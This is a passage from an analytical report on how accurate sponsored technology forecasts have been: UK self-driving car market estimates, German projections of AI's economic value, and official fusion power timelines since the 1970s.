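Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the Centre simply inflated its forecasts. It cut its own estimate for 2025 by more than nine tenths, to far below the commercial forecasts that the first edition had relied on, and its forecast for the world market also fell. But a sponsor that wants to keep a large headline figure can safely lower the near-term estimates, which readers will soon be able to check, and put the growth in years that nobody can check for a long time. An honest forecaster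 might do the same for a different reason. By 2019 there was plenty of evidence that 2025 would be disappointing and very little about 2035, so there was little reason to lower the later figure. Neither account explains very well why the 2035 figure rose.

The 2020 forecast tested a scenario that the 2017 edition had left out, in which North America pulls ahead after 2025 while Britain and the rest of Europe fall behind. In that scenario, Connected Places Catapult put the British market in 2035 at £17.8 billion, well under half of the central estimate. Events so far have been closer to this scenario. Self-driving taxis were already running in many American cities when Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) covered the first such service in London.

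### What the minister announced

On 13 January 2021 the transport minister, Rachel Maclean, presented the second edition at CES, a large technology trade show. The accompanying press release, *UK on the cusp of a transport revolution*, included the forecasts for 2035 of a market worth £41.7 billion, a 40 per cent share of new car sales and nearly 40,000 jobs. It left out the estimate for 2025 and the fact that the government's previous forecast for that year had been more than ten times higher.

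The fall was also easy to miss in the report, whose summary of key results compares the two editions only for 2035. The comparison for 2025 is in a chart on page 36. The trade magazine Fleet World reported the 42 per cent increase. The government has since marked the 2017 edition as withdrawn because a newer one replaced it. This is routine, but the £19 billion figure now appears only in a document with a withdrawal notice. The Catapult used the £41.7 billion figure again in the opening line of *A glimpse into the near-future of autonomous road transport*.

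### What happened in 2025

Britain probably had few or no sales of self-driving cars to the public in 2025, because personal driverless cars were still not legal on its roads in January 2026 (Autocar, *Waymo self-driving Jaguar I-Pace taxis begin testing in UK*, 2026). A 2018 act had created a list of vehicles that could lawfully drive themselves, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains, but the list included no private car on sale. Companies were testing some self-driving vehicles with safety drivers, but were not selling them to the public.

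The number of self-driving cars sold for use on British roads in 2025 was zero or negligible, below the central and low forecasts in both the 2017 and 2020 editions. The 2017 edition forecast 790,000 cars and vans in its central case and 7,000 in its low case. The 2020 edition forecast 44,000 cars in its central case and 19,000 in its low case.

The 2017 low case was off by 7,000 vehicles in a market of more than three million, so for practical purposes it was right. It came from a McKinsey forecast that the contractors already had when they chose BCG's for the central case. The 2020 low case was less accurate, although the Centre had two more years of evidence when it wrote it. The 2020 revision had raised the low case and lowered the high case, and the outcome fell outside this narrower range.

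People could still disagree about what counts as a self-driving car. British buyers could pay Tesla for a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability", and the 2017 contractors used its $3,000 price as a guide to what such software might cost. But a Tesla with this package is still a Level 2 car, and both editions excluded Level 2 cars.

British sales would probably not have come close to the central forecast even if the law had been ready, given how few Germans bought Level 3 cars. Earlier approval might have raised sales to hundreds or perhaps a few thousand, which could have met the low forecast.

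### Self-driving cars on British roads, 2021 to 2027

The 2020 forecast presented light regulation as a British advantage. Companies could test driverless vehicles on public roads without a new act of Parliament, which the Catapult thought would attract investment. This was a sensible point about testing, but selling self-driving cars also requires laws that establish who is responsible for a crash and who decides whether a car is safe enough. Britain took years to settle these questions.

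The first date to pass was 2021. In the January 2021 release, the government said it had consulted on allowing automated lane-keeping systems "on UK roads as early as this year". These systems keep a car in its lane in slow motorway traffic without the driver watching. Four years later, private buyers still could not lawfully use them.

The UK government's *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (2022), a policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament in August 2022, had the next date in its title and promised the benefits of self-driving vehicles in its subtitle. Parliament did not pass the law needed to put such vehicles into general use until 2024. The Automated Vehicles Act covers the authorisation of vehicles, their regulation once in use, the investigation of incidents, and permits for passenger services. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent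 human drivers". Most of the act needed detailed regulations before it could take effect, and was still not in force at the end of 2025.

In June 2025 the government moved the target date for pilot taxi and bus services with no driver from 2027 to spring 2026, with the full act to follow in late 2027. According to Jones Day, officials planned to bring the section on passenger permits into force early so that the pilots could go ahead. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Waymo planned to carry passengers in London by the third quarter of the year.

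The new driverless permits became available in May 2026. On 3 September, Uber and the British company Wayve opened London's first self-driving taxi service to the public, with a driver behind the wheel ready to intervene. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which by law need a human driver, and that nobody had yet used the driverless permits. Passengers could therefore book a self-driving taxi in 2026, the target year, but not the driverless service that ministers had set out to allow.

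Operators in London also need consent from the city's transport authorities. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, sets out criteria for granting consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the vehicles deal with the emergency services. One chapter covers the taxi and private hire trade and its possible job losses, which both market forecasts had placed outside their scope.

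The carmakers' trade body, SMMT, expects a broader roll-out once the act takes full effect in late 2027. The 2020 forecast's central case is that 377,000 self-driving cars will be sold in Britain in 2030, about one new car in eight. If the timetable holds, carmakers will have a little over two years to reach that level from zero. The two German makers that had Level 3 cars on sale have just withdrawn them.

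In November 2026 the motoring magazine *Auto Express* published an article giving another date, *2027 will be the UK's year of the self-driving car* (McNamara, 2026). The article covered new models from BMW, Renault and Chinese makers. The industry labels these cars "L2++", meaning advanced driver assistance, so neither forecast would count them.

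## Germany's forecasts of value added from AI

Germany's economics ministry also paid for a forecast of what artificial intelligence (AI) would add to manufacturing. In *Potenziale der Künstlichen Intelligenz im produzierenden Gewerbe in Deutschland*, Seifert, Bürger and colleagues (2018) predicted that AI would bring the sector an extra €31.8 billion of gross value added by 2023, about a third of its growth over five years. This forecast is harder to check than those for self-driving cars, because the cars on sale can be counted but no statistical office measures what AI adds to manufacturing.

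iit, an innovation institute in Berlin, wrote the study as "accompanying research" for PAiCE, a programme in which the ministry funded industrial technologies such as 3D printing and digital platforms. iit's parent company, VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, administers research funding for German ministries. The study's recommendations included more AI research and a larger role for German AI suppliers in publicly funded projects. So iit, like the ministry, had an interest in the funding continuing. There is no sign that either of them adjusted a number, and the report gives enough detail to reconstruct most of the calculation.

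### How iit arrived at 31.8 billion euros

The growth rate came from a 2017 study by Mark Purdy and Paul Daugherty of Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services. They modelled 12 countries and 16 industries and estimated that by 2035 AI could add 2.3 percentage points a year to manufacturing growth worldwide. They chose 2035 because they assumed AI would need that long to have its full effect.

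Seifert and colleagues needed figures for 2019 to 2023, so they interpolated along a straight line. They did not state where the line began, but one that rises from zero in 2015 to 2.3 in 2035 gives exactly their average:

(0.46 + 0.575 + 0.69 + 0.805 + 0.92) ÷ 5 = 0.69 percentage points a year

They then assumed that manufacturing would grow by 1.5 per cent a year without AI. The claim that AI would supply a third of the growth follows directly from these two rates:

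0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 1.5) ≈ 0.32

A gloomier outlook for German industry would therefore have raised AI's share, even if AI itself did nothing more.

The straight-line assumption is the weakest step. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, and a curve that rose slowly at first and still reached 2.3 in 2035 would have put much less of the gain before 2023. The assumption also turned a statement about what AI could do by 2035 into a near-term forecast. The report's title refers to "potentials", but its summary gives the €31.8 billion as the gain from using AI over the next five years.

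The starting value looks too large as well. The study forecast total growth of €100.6 billion, which at 2.19 per cent a year implies that the sector began with about €880 billion of value added. IW Consult's 2023 study *Der digitale Faktor* put industry at 20 per cent of German value added, or about €700 billion. The difference probably arises because the German term in iit's title, *produzierendes Gewerbe*, officially covers construction and energy too. If so, the €31.8 billion is roughly a quarter too high as a figure for factories alone.

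As a check, Seifert and colleagues noted that 0.69 fell within another study's estimate that AI would add between 0.2 and 1.0 per cent a year to national output. That range is so wide that the check was unlikely to fail. The same calculation gives about €9 billion at the low end of the range and €46 billion at the high end. The summary gave only the €31.8 billion figure, with no low or high case.

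### Whom the researchers surveyed

The longest chapter presents an online survey from the winter of 2017–18 that was not used to calculate the €31.8 billion. The researchers questioned 230 people: 90 from manufacturers, 63 from companies selling AI, and 77 scientists. They called the sample representative, although they had recruited some participants through mailing lists for PAiCE and two other programmes that the ministry funded.

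The researchers acknowledged in footnotes that this choice over-represented early adopters. They defended it by arguing that other firms would later follow the direction set by early adopters. That argument is itself a forecast, and it includes no estimate of when the other firms would follow.

Between 8 and 36 per cent of the manufacturers reported using AI, depending on the business function, including firms that were only experimenting. For 2023 they expected use to range from 40 per cent in finance and legal work to 69 per cent in research and customer service. The companies selling AI expected higher use than their customers did in every function. Seifert and colleagues described this as natural, and it is, but it is also a reason to give the sellers' answers less weight.

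Most survey respondents thought manufacturers lacked the skilled staff to use AI well. The growth calculation has no term for skills, so this finding could not lower the forecast.

### What ZEW found for the same ministry

Two years later the ministry published an estimate of what AI had already contributed. Rammer (2020), in *Auf Künstliche Intelligenz kommt es an* ("AI is what matters"), used the survey behind Germany's official innovation statistics, which is run by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. He found that 5.8 per cent of firms in industry and business services used AI in 2019, whereas the iit study had quoted a consultancy's figure of 46 per cent for German companies.

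The gap is smaller when firms are weighted by size. Companies using AI accounted for 23 per cent of revenue, because large companies were much more likely to use it. But the official survey provides little evidence that AI was already spreading through German industry when iit made its forecast.

To estimate AI's contribution, Rammer compared AI users with other firms and used regressions to allow for differences in size, age, industry, research spending and software skills. He found that AI users' profits were higher by 1.3 per cent of their revenue than those of otherwise similar firms. These firms had revenue of about €1,250 billion, so a small difference in margins makes a large national figure:

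€1,250 billion × 1.3% ≈ €16 billion

Rammer himself credited AI with about €15 billion of profit in 2018, or 6 per cent of all pre-tax profits in the firms covered. He also credited it with €11 billion of revenue from products new to their market and about 48,000 jobs. But he found no significant effect on revenue growth or productivity. Sales of the new products had replaced sales of older ones.

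Although profits are part of value added, the €15 billion doesn't show that AI had delivered almost half of iit's forecast five years early. Rammer's figure includes services, and he warned that the link between AI and success is not simple cause and effect, because firms choose AI as part of a wider strategy. A company with high margins can also afford to experiment with AI. And if AI helps one firm win customers from another, the first firm's profit rises while the country's output may stay the same.

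That warning is on page 12. The executive summary, which more people will have read, says that firms earned the higher margins because of AI, but it also says plainly that AI had not made its users more productive. The ministry published this through its public relations department, although a sponsor of AI programmes would hardly have chosen that message. This counts against the idea that the ministry suppressed unwelcome results, at least in this case.

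### What happened by 2023

Seifert and colleagues expected value added to be about 11 per cent higher in 2023 than at the start of the forecast period. They did not say whether this included inflation, but 1.5 per cent a year would have been a very low rate if it did. After inflation, German manufacturing produced roughly as much value in 2023 as in 2018, having been hit by the pandemic in 2020 and the energy crisis in 2022. Its value added grew in current prices only because prices rose.

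The forecast of total growth was wrong, but the forecast of AI's contribution may still have been right. The €31.8 billion is the difference between German industry with AI and the same industry without it, which nobody can observe. Output might have fallen further without AI. Expressing AI's contribution as a share of growth is also meaningless when there is hardly any growth.

The small size of the predicted effect makes the problem worse. According to the iit forecast, AI would raise output by about 3.6 per cent over five years, but the pandemic cut output by more than that in one year. The gain from AI could have matched the forecast and still not been visible in the totals.

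National accounts do not isolate AI's contribution either, because they divide output by industry, and AI is used in all of them. If a machine maker uses software to predict when a part will fail, any gain appears as value added in mechanical engineering, mixed with the effects of prices, orders and exchange rates. Firms also have to train staff and reorganise work before they benefit, so productivity may fall at first and rise only later. Rammer suggested this as a reason he found no productivity gain. Since gains may be delayed, his results for 2018 cannot rule out gains by 2023.

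Estimates based on firms' own reports depend heavily on which revenue is attributed to AI. *Der Deutschland Case* (2026), a study for eco, the German internet industry's association, put revenue from AI-supported product innovations at more than €120 billion. Rammer's €11 billion was for an earlier year and counted only revenue that firms would not have had without AI. Both figures measure revenue rather than value added. A car with an AI-based parking aid might count towards the first figure at its full price, but towards the second only if the aid was the reason for the sale.

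Adoption is easier to check than value added. IW Consult surveyed 2,068 companies in the summer of 2023 and found that 31 per cent of industrial firms used AI at all. The manufacturers in iit's survey had expected adoption of at least 40 per cent in every business function. The samples differ, and iit's was tilted towards enthusiasts, so the comparison mainly shows that other firms had not followed the enthusiasts by 2023.

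Even two years later, Engels, Scheufen and Schmitz (2025) reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Wettbewerbsfaktor für die deutsche Wirtschaft* that just under 40 per cent of firms in machinery, electrical goods and vehicles used AI. Those that did mostly confined it to isolated areas and relied mainly on free tools. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was especially popular but was not among the nine applications in iit's survey. Respondents to that survey saw the most potential in areas such as predictive maintenance, robotics and smart sensors.

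These adoption figures allow a rough test of the €31.8 billion forecast. If the firms using AI in 2023 produced two thirds of manufacturing's €700 billion, a share that allows for large firms adopting it first, AI would have had to raise their value added by about 7 per cent. Such a gain is possible, but it is a lot to expect from mostly superficial use, and ZEW had found no productivity gain five years earlier. The forecast was therefore probably too high, though nobody can say by how much.

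### From Google's 330 billion to the government's 440 billion

IW Consult's *Der digitale Faktor* (2023) put the potential contribution of generative AI at €330 billion of value added, ten times the earlier figure and about 9 per cent of the national total. Google commissioned the study. IW Consult, a consultancy belonging to the German Economic Institute in Cologne, stated that its analysis was independent of the client. Another consultancy, Public First, did the modelling, building on work by Goldman Sachs on the kinds of task that generative AI could automate.

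The figure applied only if at least half of all firms used the technology and workers spent the time it saved them, about 100 hours a year each, on more productive tasks. IW Consult stated both conditions on the first page of a two-page summary. At the time, 17 per cent of firms used AI of any kind.

Google's later brochure *Wachstum schaffen mit KI* cites a 2024 calculation by IW Consult, again for Google, that a five-year delay in the deep use of generative AI would reduce potential value added in 2034 from €330 billion to €80 billion. As with the German forecast for Level 3 cars, the result depended mostly on when adoption began.

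The condition about half of firms began to disappear in Google's own material. In the foreword to Google's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a policy paper with proposals for Germany, the company's head of government affairs named the sponsor and stated the condition. Two pages later, the executive summary repeated the €330 billion figure without the condition. It instead listed strong infrastructure, skilled workers and supportive regulation as requirements, all of which Google was recommending.

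The government website of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, carries IW Consult's fact sheet *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The sheet puts the potential value added from AI at €330 billion for the country, including €67.8 billion for the state. It mentions Google only in a footnote, which refers readers to the study for its assumptions. It says that firms need to use AI more, but not that the estimate depends on half of them using it. It also reports that 18 per cent of firms in the state use generative AI, so readers who knew the condition could have seen how far it was from being met.

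The wording had also changed slightly. In 2023 IW Consult wrote that generative AI "could" contribute €330 billion, while the state's sheet uses "can". Teigen and Filkuková's experiments suggest that many readers will take "can" to mean "probably will".

The federal government cites a larger figure. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a fact sheet for the government's technology programme, Hightech Agenda Deutschland, reports that estimates of AI's market potential in Germany range from €53 billion to €440 billion. The upper figure is for value added in 2034 and consists of €330 billion from higher productivity and €110 billion from innovation. The sheet gives its source as "IW Consult, Factsheet 2026" and links to the Google study's website, but its text mentions neither Google nor the condition.

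In a 2026 letter to German policymakers, which appears in the parliament's public register of lobbying, Google confirmed that it had commissioned the €330 billion study. It added that an extension published in February 2026 raised the potential to about €440 billion by 2034. Google also used the letter to set out its position on European rules for AI, online privacy and competition.

| Document | Figure | Is Google named as sponsor? | Is the 50 per cent condition given? |
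|---|---|---|---|
| IW Consult, 2023 | €330 billion | yes | yes |
| Google, 2024, foreword | €330 billion | yes | yes |
| Google, 2024, executive summary | €330 billion | no | no |
| North Rhine-Westphalia fact sheet | €330 billion, of which €67.8 billion in the state | in a footnote | no |
| Federal High-Tech Agenda fact sheet | €440 billion, including the €330 billion | no | no |

The federal sheet deserves some credit for giving a range and for calling the €440 billion a potential, but the two ends of the range measure different things. The €53 billion is a forecast of what customers will spend on AI products in 2032. The €440 billion is what the whole economy might gain from using them. Both could be right at once, so the range doesn't indicate how uncertain either figure is.

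No public body commissioned the €330 billion estimate, but it appears in the government's fact sheets, where readers are likely to take it for an official estimate. This matters for any comparison between sponsors, because a figure in a government document may come from a company that sells the technology. A sponsor can also inform readers better, as the state-owned development bank KfW (2026) did when it wrote in its own study of AI in medium-sized firms that the full economic potential depends on broad diffusion.

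Half of German firms may well be using AI before 2034, since 37 per cent of those Engels and colleagues surveyed in 2025 already did. But it is unclear whether that would meet the condition, because IW Consult's summary requires only that firms use generative AI, while Google's brochure refers to deep use. A company whose staff occasionally draft emails with a free chatbot would meet only the first version.

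## Fusion power: government programme dates since the 1970s

Unlike AI's contribution to German factories, which nobody can measure, the arrival of fusion power is easy to verify. Since the 1970s, governments have published dates by which a fusion plant would sell electricity, but none does. Most of those dates depended on budgets that governments never provided, so the forecasters' defenders usually argue that the forecasters cannot be blamed for the missed dates.

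### Energy gain and electricity

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It needs temperatures of around 100 million degrees. Most public programmes try to hold the hot gas, or plasma, with strong magnetic fields in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Others compress a pellet of fuel with lasers.

People often confuse three fusion milestones. Gain in the fuel means that the fusion reactions release more energy than the heating puts in. Gain for the whole plant means that it generates more electricity than its magnets, lasers and pumps use. Commercial power means doing this reliably and at a price customers will pay. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, got about 3 megajoules from a pellet that received 2 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew roughly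 300 megajoules from the grid. No experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility uses, according to *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026).

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, should release ten times as much power as its heating systems put into the plasma, but it will not generate electricity. Most official dates refer to a demonstration reactor, which would generate electricity.

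### The 1976 American plan

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran American energy research in the mid-1970s, produced its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* in 1976. The plan came from the division that would spend the money, with advice from the laboratories that would build the machines. It was therefore not strictly a commissioned forecast, and the forecasters had a more direct interest in what it predicted than an outside consultancy would have had.

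The planners noted that the need for fusion, the nation's intent and the funding were "finally decided by others". So they offered five programmes, called logics, each with its own budget and date. The costs cover the period from 1978 until the first demonstration reactor starts.

| Logic | Pace of work | Demonstration reactor | Cost in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | perhaps never | no total |
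| II | New projects wait until there is money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | "Aggressive" | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Many problems tackled in parallel | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Every reasonable request met at once | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic IV delivers a reactor twelve years earlier than Logic II and costs less, because the laboratories run for fewer years. The cost of building so many machines at once outweighs this saving only in Logic V. The table therefore supports larger annual budgets, whether or not the planners intended it to.

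ERDA worked out Logic III in the most detail. A large American tokamak, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), would start in 1981. An ignition test would follow in the mid-1980s, a machine producing net electricity in the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. The planners called 1998 the "earliest possible" date on this path. If they chose in 1979 to wait for more results, the date would move to 2004, and some rival designs would not be ready before 2007.

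The 1998 date also depended on the physics going well at each step, and the schedule left little time to learn from one machine before building the next. Construction funding for the demonstration reactor was due to start in 1992, one year after it ended for the previous machine. So even with full funding, 1998 was closer to a best case than a central case.

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a Congressional Research Service history (Rowberg, 2000), reports that the administration chose a slower pace, and that Congress heard in 1976 that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee in charge called this delay "unacceptable" and added money to meet a date in the late 1990s.

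In 1971 officials told Congress that, with enough funding, they could show by 1980 that fusion was scientifically feasible, and Congress gave them more than they had asked for. In 1974 they postponed the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. A congressional committee told them to hurry, but again raised the programme's funding authorisation. Officials were learning that early dates attracted money and later ones drew complaints, although in these years they got more money even when they postponed a date.

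### The 1980 act and later American targets

The U.S. Congress then wrote the date into law with *Public Law 96-386* (1980), which called for an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Carter's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980) gave the year as 2000.

The Department of Energy, ERDA's successor, was more cautious than Congress. It had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). In 1979 it had estimated that a plant in 1995 would cost $12.1 billion and one in 2000 would cost $11.9 billion, in 1981 dollars. The totals are almost equal, but the faster plan needed more than $1 billion in some years, which Rowberg thinks is why the department never pursued it.

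Congress authorised the programme but did not appropriate the money for it. By 1984 the department was telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. In 1990 an advisory panel recommended a new target of a demonstration plant in 2025, which the department adopted. Dean (2004) records in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the panel assumed a budget rising from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. The actual budget for 1996 was $244 million.

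According to AIP, a federation of American physics societies, a review found the 2025 target reasonable "if the necessary funds are available". That target also lapsed for lack of money. In 1996 Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third and told the Department of Energy to concentrate on science, and the restructured programme had no target date. The department shut down its TFTR test reactor in 1997 and left the international ITER reactor project in 1998, though the United States later rejoined.

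### Planned and actual budgets

Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, and he later ran an association that promotes fusion. His history shows the plan's budget curve above the actual one, and defenders of the 1976 dates usually cite this gap. Their argument can be checked year by year against Rowberg's table of appropriations. The table below converts Rowberg's figures to millions of 1978 dollars.

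| Fiscal year | Logic II (reactor in 2005) | Logic III (reactor in 1998) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 231 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 168 |
| Total, 1978–98 | 10,900 | 15,500 | 4,500 |

Actual spending was above the Logic II path in 1978 and 1979 and below it every year after. Over the 21 years, the programme received 29 per cent of the Logic III budget and 41 per cent of what Logic II required by the end of that period. Logic I, research without a fixed goal, was closest to what happened. The planners had written in the 1976 plan that at this pace "a practical fusion power system might never be built", and that forecast has held up so far.

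The defence is therefore right that nobody can count 1998 as a miss. It is harder to tell whether the money would have produced a reactor on time, but there is some evidence, because governments did pay for a few of the steps.

The US government funded the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which ERDA expected to start in mid-1981. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, a respectable result for a machine of that size. But TFTR was meant to burn deuterium and tritium, and it did not do so until the end of 1993. Tight budgets explain some of that delay. According to Rowberg, though, Congress saw the demonstration of scientific feasibility postponed several times while the project was running.

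The National Ignition Facility is a cleaner test, since its funding came from the defence budget and was much larger. In 2004 Dean wrote that the facility was aiming for ignition around 2010. It achieved ignition in 2022, about twelve years late. The laser was finished in 2009, so most of the delay came from physics that the scientists had not understood.

The strongest evidence against the plan is its cost estimates. ERDA estimated that building the experimental reactor that would make net electricity would cost $800 million, and the demonstration reactor $1.2 billion (about $2 billion and $2.9 billion in 2000 prices). *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the EU's auditors now put Europe's contribution to ITER alone at €25.8 billion, and ITER will make no electricity. Some of the difference is due to inflation since 2000,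 and some to the cost of sharing work among many countries. But the difference is so large that the full Logic III budget would probably have run out well before the demonstration reactor was finished.

A fair assessment would score each of the plan's forecasts separately. The 1998 date gets no score because it was conditional on a budget that was never provided. The start of TFTR counts as about eighteen months late, and the construction cost estimates count as several times too low. ERDA described five possible futures without saying how likely each was, so the plan could not be wrong about the budget. Logic III needed annual spending to reach nearly six times its 1976 level after inflation, and the planners could have said that funding on that scale was unlikely to last for two decades.

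Funding was not entirely a matter of luck either. Dean blames the end of the energy crisis, and cheaper oil certainly mattered, but Rowberg thinks Congress also changed its attitude once it realised that a commercial plant was several decades away. If so, slow progress was one reason the money stopped, and a defence of the programme that blames only outside events leaves this out.

### ITER's schedule and cost

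Governments did pay for one large tokamak, ITER. Seven partners, including the EU and the United States, signed the agreement in November 2006. They first expected the machine to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016, according to Feore. By 2016 the estimated construction cost was about €20 billion, and a new schedule put the first plasma in 2025. The 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034.

So ITER was ten years from starting in 2006, nine years in 2016 and ten years in 2024.

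ITER's managers object to comparing the last two dates. The first plasma in the 2016 baseline was to be a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, followed by years of assembly, whereas the new start date is for operation at 15 megaamperes, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. ITER (2024) described the old milestone as having "relatively minimal scientific value". Measured by equivalent milestones, the delay is three years for full magnetic energy (2033 to 2036) and four years for operation with deuterium and tritium (2035 to 2039), while operation with deuterium alone stays at about 2035.

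This objection is fair, but it reflects badly on the 2016 schedule. For eight years the project's best-known date was for an event that ITER now thinks has almost no scientific value. A country that wanted to know when ITER would produce useful results should have watched the 2035 date, which has moved much less.

In a presentation, Alain Becoulet, a senior ITER manager, attributed the delay to late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". The French nuclear safety authority had halted assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding. Physics World reported that the new schedule adds about €5 billion to the cost. ITER gives no total cost because the partners supply most of the components instead of paying for them through a common budget. The European auditors' figure of €25.8 billion, which rose by €4.2 billion in 2025, covers only the EU's share.

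Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, wrote that the governing council had signalled overall approval of the 2024 schedule and approved costs up to 2028, but that governments still had to agree. Construction is ahead of schedule so far. The sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections was installed almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the seventh in November. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives spring or mid-2027 for the last two. This progress is encouraging, but the hardest parts of the schedule come after the vessel is closed.

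### What ITER is said to be worth

In 2018 two consultancies, Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics, estimated for the European Commission that ITER had brought the EU economy about €4.8 billion of gross value added and 34,000 job-years between 2008 and 2017. A job-year is one person's work for a year. Cambridge Econometrics had also worked on the British vehicle forecast of 2017.

These figures count contract spending as a source of value. The EU paid firms to make magnets and put up buildings, the firms paid their staff and suppliers, and an economic model added up the resulting income. That income was real, but it is a gross effect. The same money spent on railways would also have paid engineers, so the gain from choosing ITER is the difference between the income each would generate, which is usually far smaller. The €4.8 billion would also be the same if ITER never produced a plasma, so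 it is not evidence about fusion.

Forecasts of the value of fusion itself are much larger and are for much later dates. When the European Commission presented its first fusion strategy on 2 December 2026, the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, cited projections of a €2 trillion market by 2080. Other forecasters leave fusion out. Griffiths, Pearson and colleagues complain in *The commercialisation of fusion for the energy market* that the International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, omits it from its outlook for 2050.

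### Current government targets

The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) announces the aim of being the first to commercialise fusion energy. The strategy document refers to accelerating "EU fusion commercialisation by 2034", a date that is easy to misread. It is the deadline for having rules, finance and industrial support in place so that companies can start to build plants. As Feore points out, it is not a target for generating electricity. The Commission also wants two pilot facilities running by the early 2030s, neither of which would generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) adds that interested member states would have to pay for them, so this date is also conditional.

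Britain has the clearest target. It plans to complete an electricity-generating prototype plant by 2040 through its STEP programme. Germany's government wants the first fusion power plant to be German, an ambition repeated in a photo caption in News.at's *Fusionsenergie soll Europas Energieunabhängigkeit stärken* (2026). That ambition has no date, so it cannot fall behind schedule. Japan revised its strategy in 2025 and now aims to demonstrate power generation in the 2030s.

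The American position has changed most. In November 2025 the Department of Energy announced a new Office of Fusion, which Fusion Energy Base contrasts with the 1996 retreat from a goal-oriented programme. Under the department's 2025 roadmap, public test facilities are meant to be ready in time for private companies to expand in the 2030s. The companies are left to build the power plants and bear the risk of missing the date.

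Private firms make bolder promises than government programmes. Takeda (2023) reviewed past predictions about fusion and notes that three in four companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s. Helion, an American start-up, had promised commercial fusion before 2030. Worrall (2026) reported a delay in *Helion Admits Technical Problems are Delaying their Nuclear Fusion Timetable*, published on a blog that is hostile to climate policy. Investors do not seem worried, as fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. These firms depend on investors as much as public laboratories depend on ministries, so their dates are no more neutral than official ones.

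### Is fusion always thirty years away?

The table below lists the main official dates, with slippage measured to December 2026 or to the date now planned. For the unfunded American targets, it shows only how much time has passed.

| Promise | Made in | Promised date | Interval | Slippage | Was it funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US demonstration reactor, Logic III | 1976 | 1998 | 22 years | 28 years and counting | no |
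| US demonstration reactor, slower pace | 1976 | 2005–2010 | 29–34 years | at least 16 years and counting | only at first |
| US engineering device | 1980 | 1990 | 10 years | 36 years and counting | no |
| US demonstration reactor | 1980 | 2000 | 20 years | 26 years and counting | no |
| US demonstration reactor | 1990 | 2025 | 35 years | 1 year and counting | no |
| Ignition with lasers, US | 2004 | about 2010 | 6 years | 12 years | yes |
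| Start of ITER | 2006 | 2016 | 10 years | 18 years | yes |
| Start of ITER | 2016 | 2025 | 9 years | 9 years, for a fuller start | yes |
| ITER with deuterium and tritium | 2016 | 2035 | 19 years | 4 years | yes |
| British prototype plant, STEP | 2019 | 2040 | 21 years | not yet due | in part |

All four funded promises slipped, though by much less than the unfunded ones. The funded promises were also easier to meet, since none of them required a plant to produce electricity.

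According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Official forecasts have put a demonstration reactor 20 to 35 years away, so the joke is about right on average. The interval was shortest when American budgets were growing and longest after they had shrunk. Drawing on his sixty years in plasma physics, Turchi (2022) proposes in *Fusion power's future* that the reactor is always as many years away as the programmes are old. American fusion research began in 1951, so his rule predicts a wait of 25 years in 1976 and 39 years in 1990, surprisingly close to the official figures of 22 and 35. By 2019 the rule predicted 68 years, but the British government promised a reactor in 21.

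Takeda tested the joke that fusion is always decades away on 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 in which researchers said when they expected fusion. The expected wait for a demonstration rose to a peak of 29.2 years in 2006, then fell. The expected wait for commercial power peaked at 53 years in 2001. Takeda later told Gizmodo that scientists now expect fusion in 17.8 years and described this as progress.

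That conclusion needs some care. A shorter expected wait is a change in opinion, and the 1970s show that opinion can be wrong for a long time. It is more useful to convert the waits into calendar dates:

2006 + 29.2 ≈ 2035

2022 + 17.8 ≈ 2040

Over sixteen years, the expected date moved about five years later. If fusion had stayed thirty years away, the date would have moved sixteen years, and if the 2006 forecasts had been right on average, it would not have moved at all. So researchers have been too optimistic since 2006, but the expected wait has shortened. Takeda is also chief strategist of a Japanese fusion company, although anyone can check the publication count. Because the sample consists of researchers in the field, whose work depends on public money or, increasingly, on investors, it cannot show what people with nothing to gain would have predicted.

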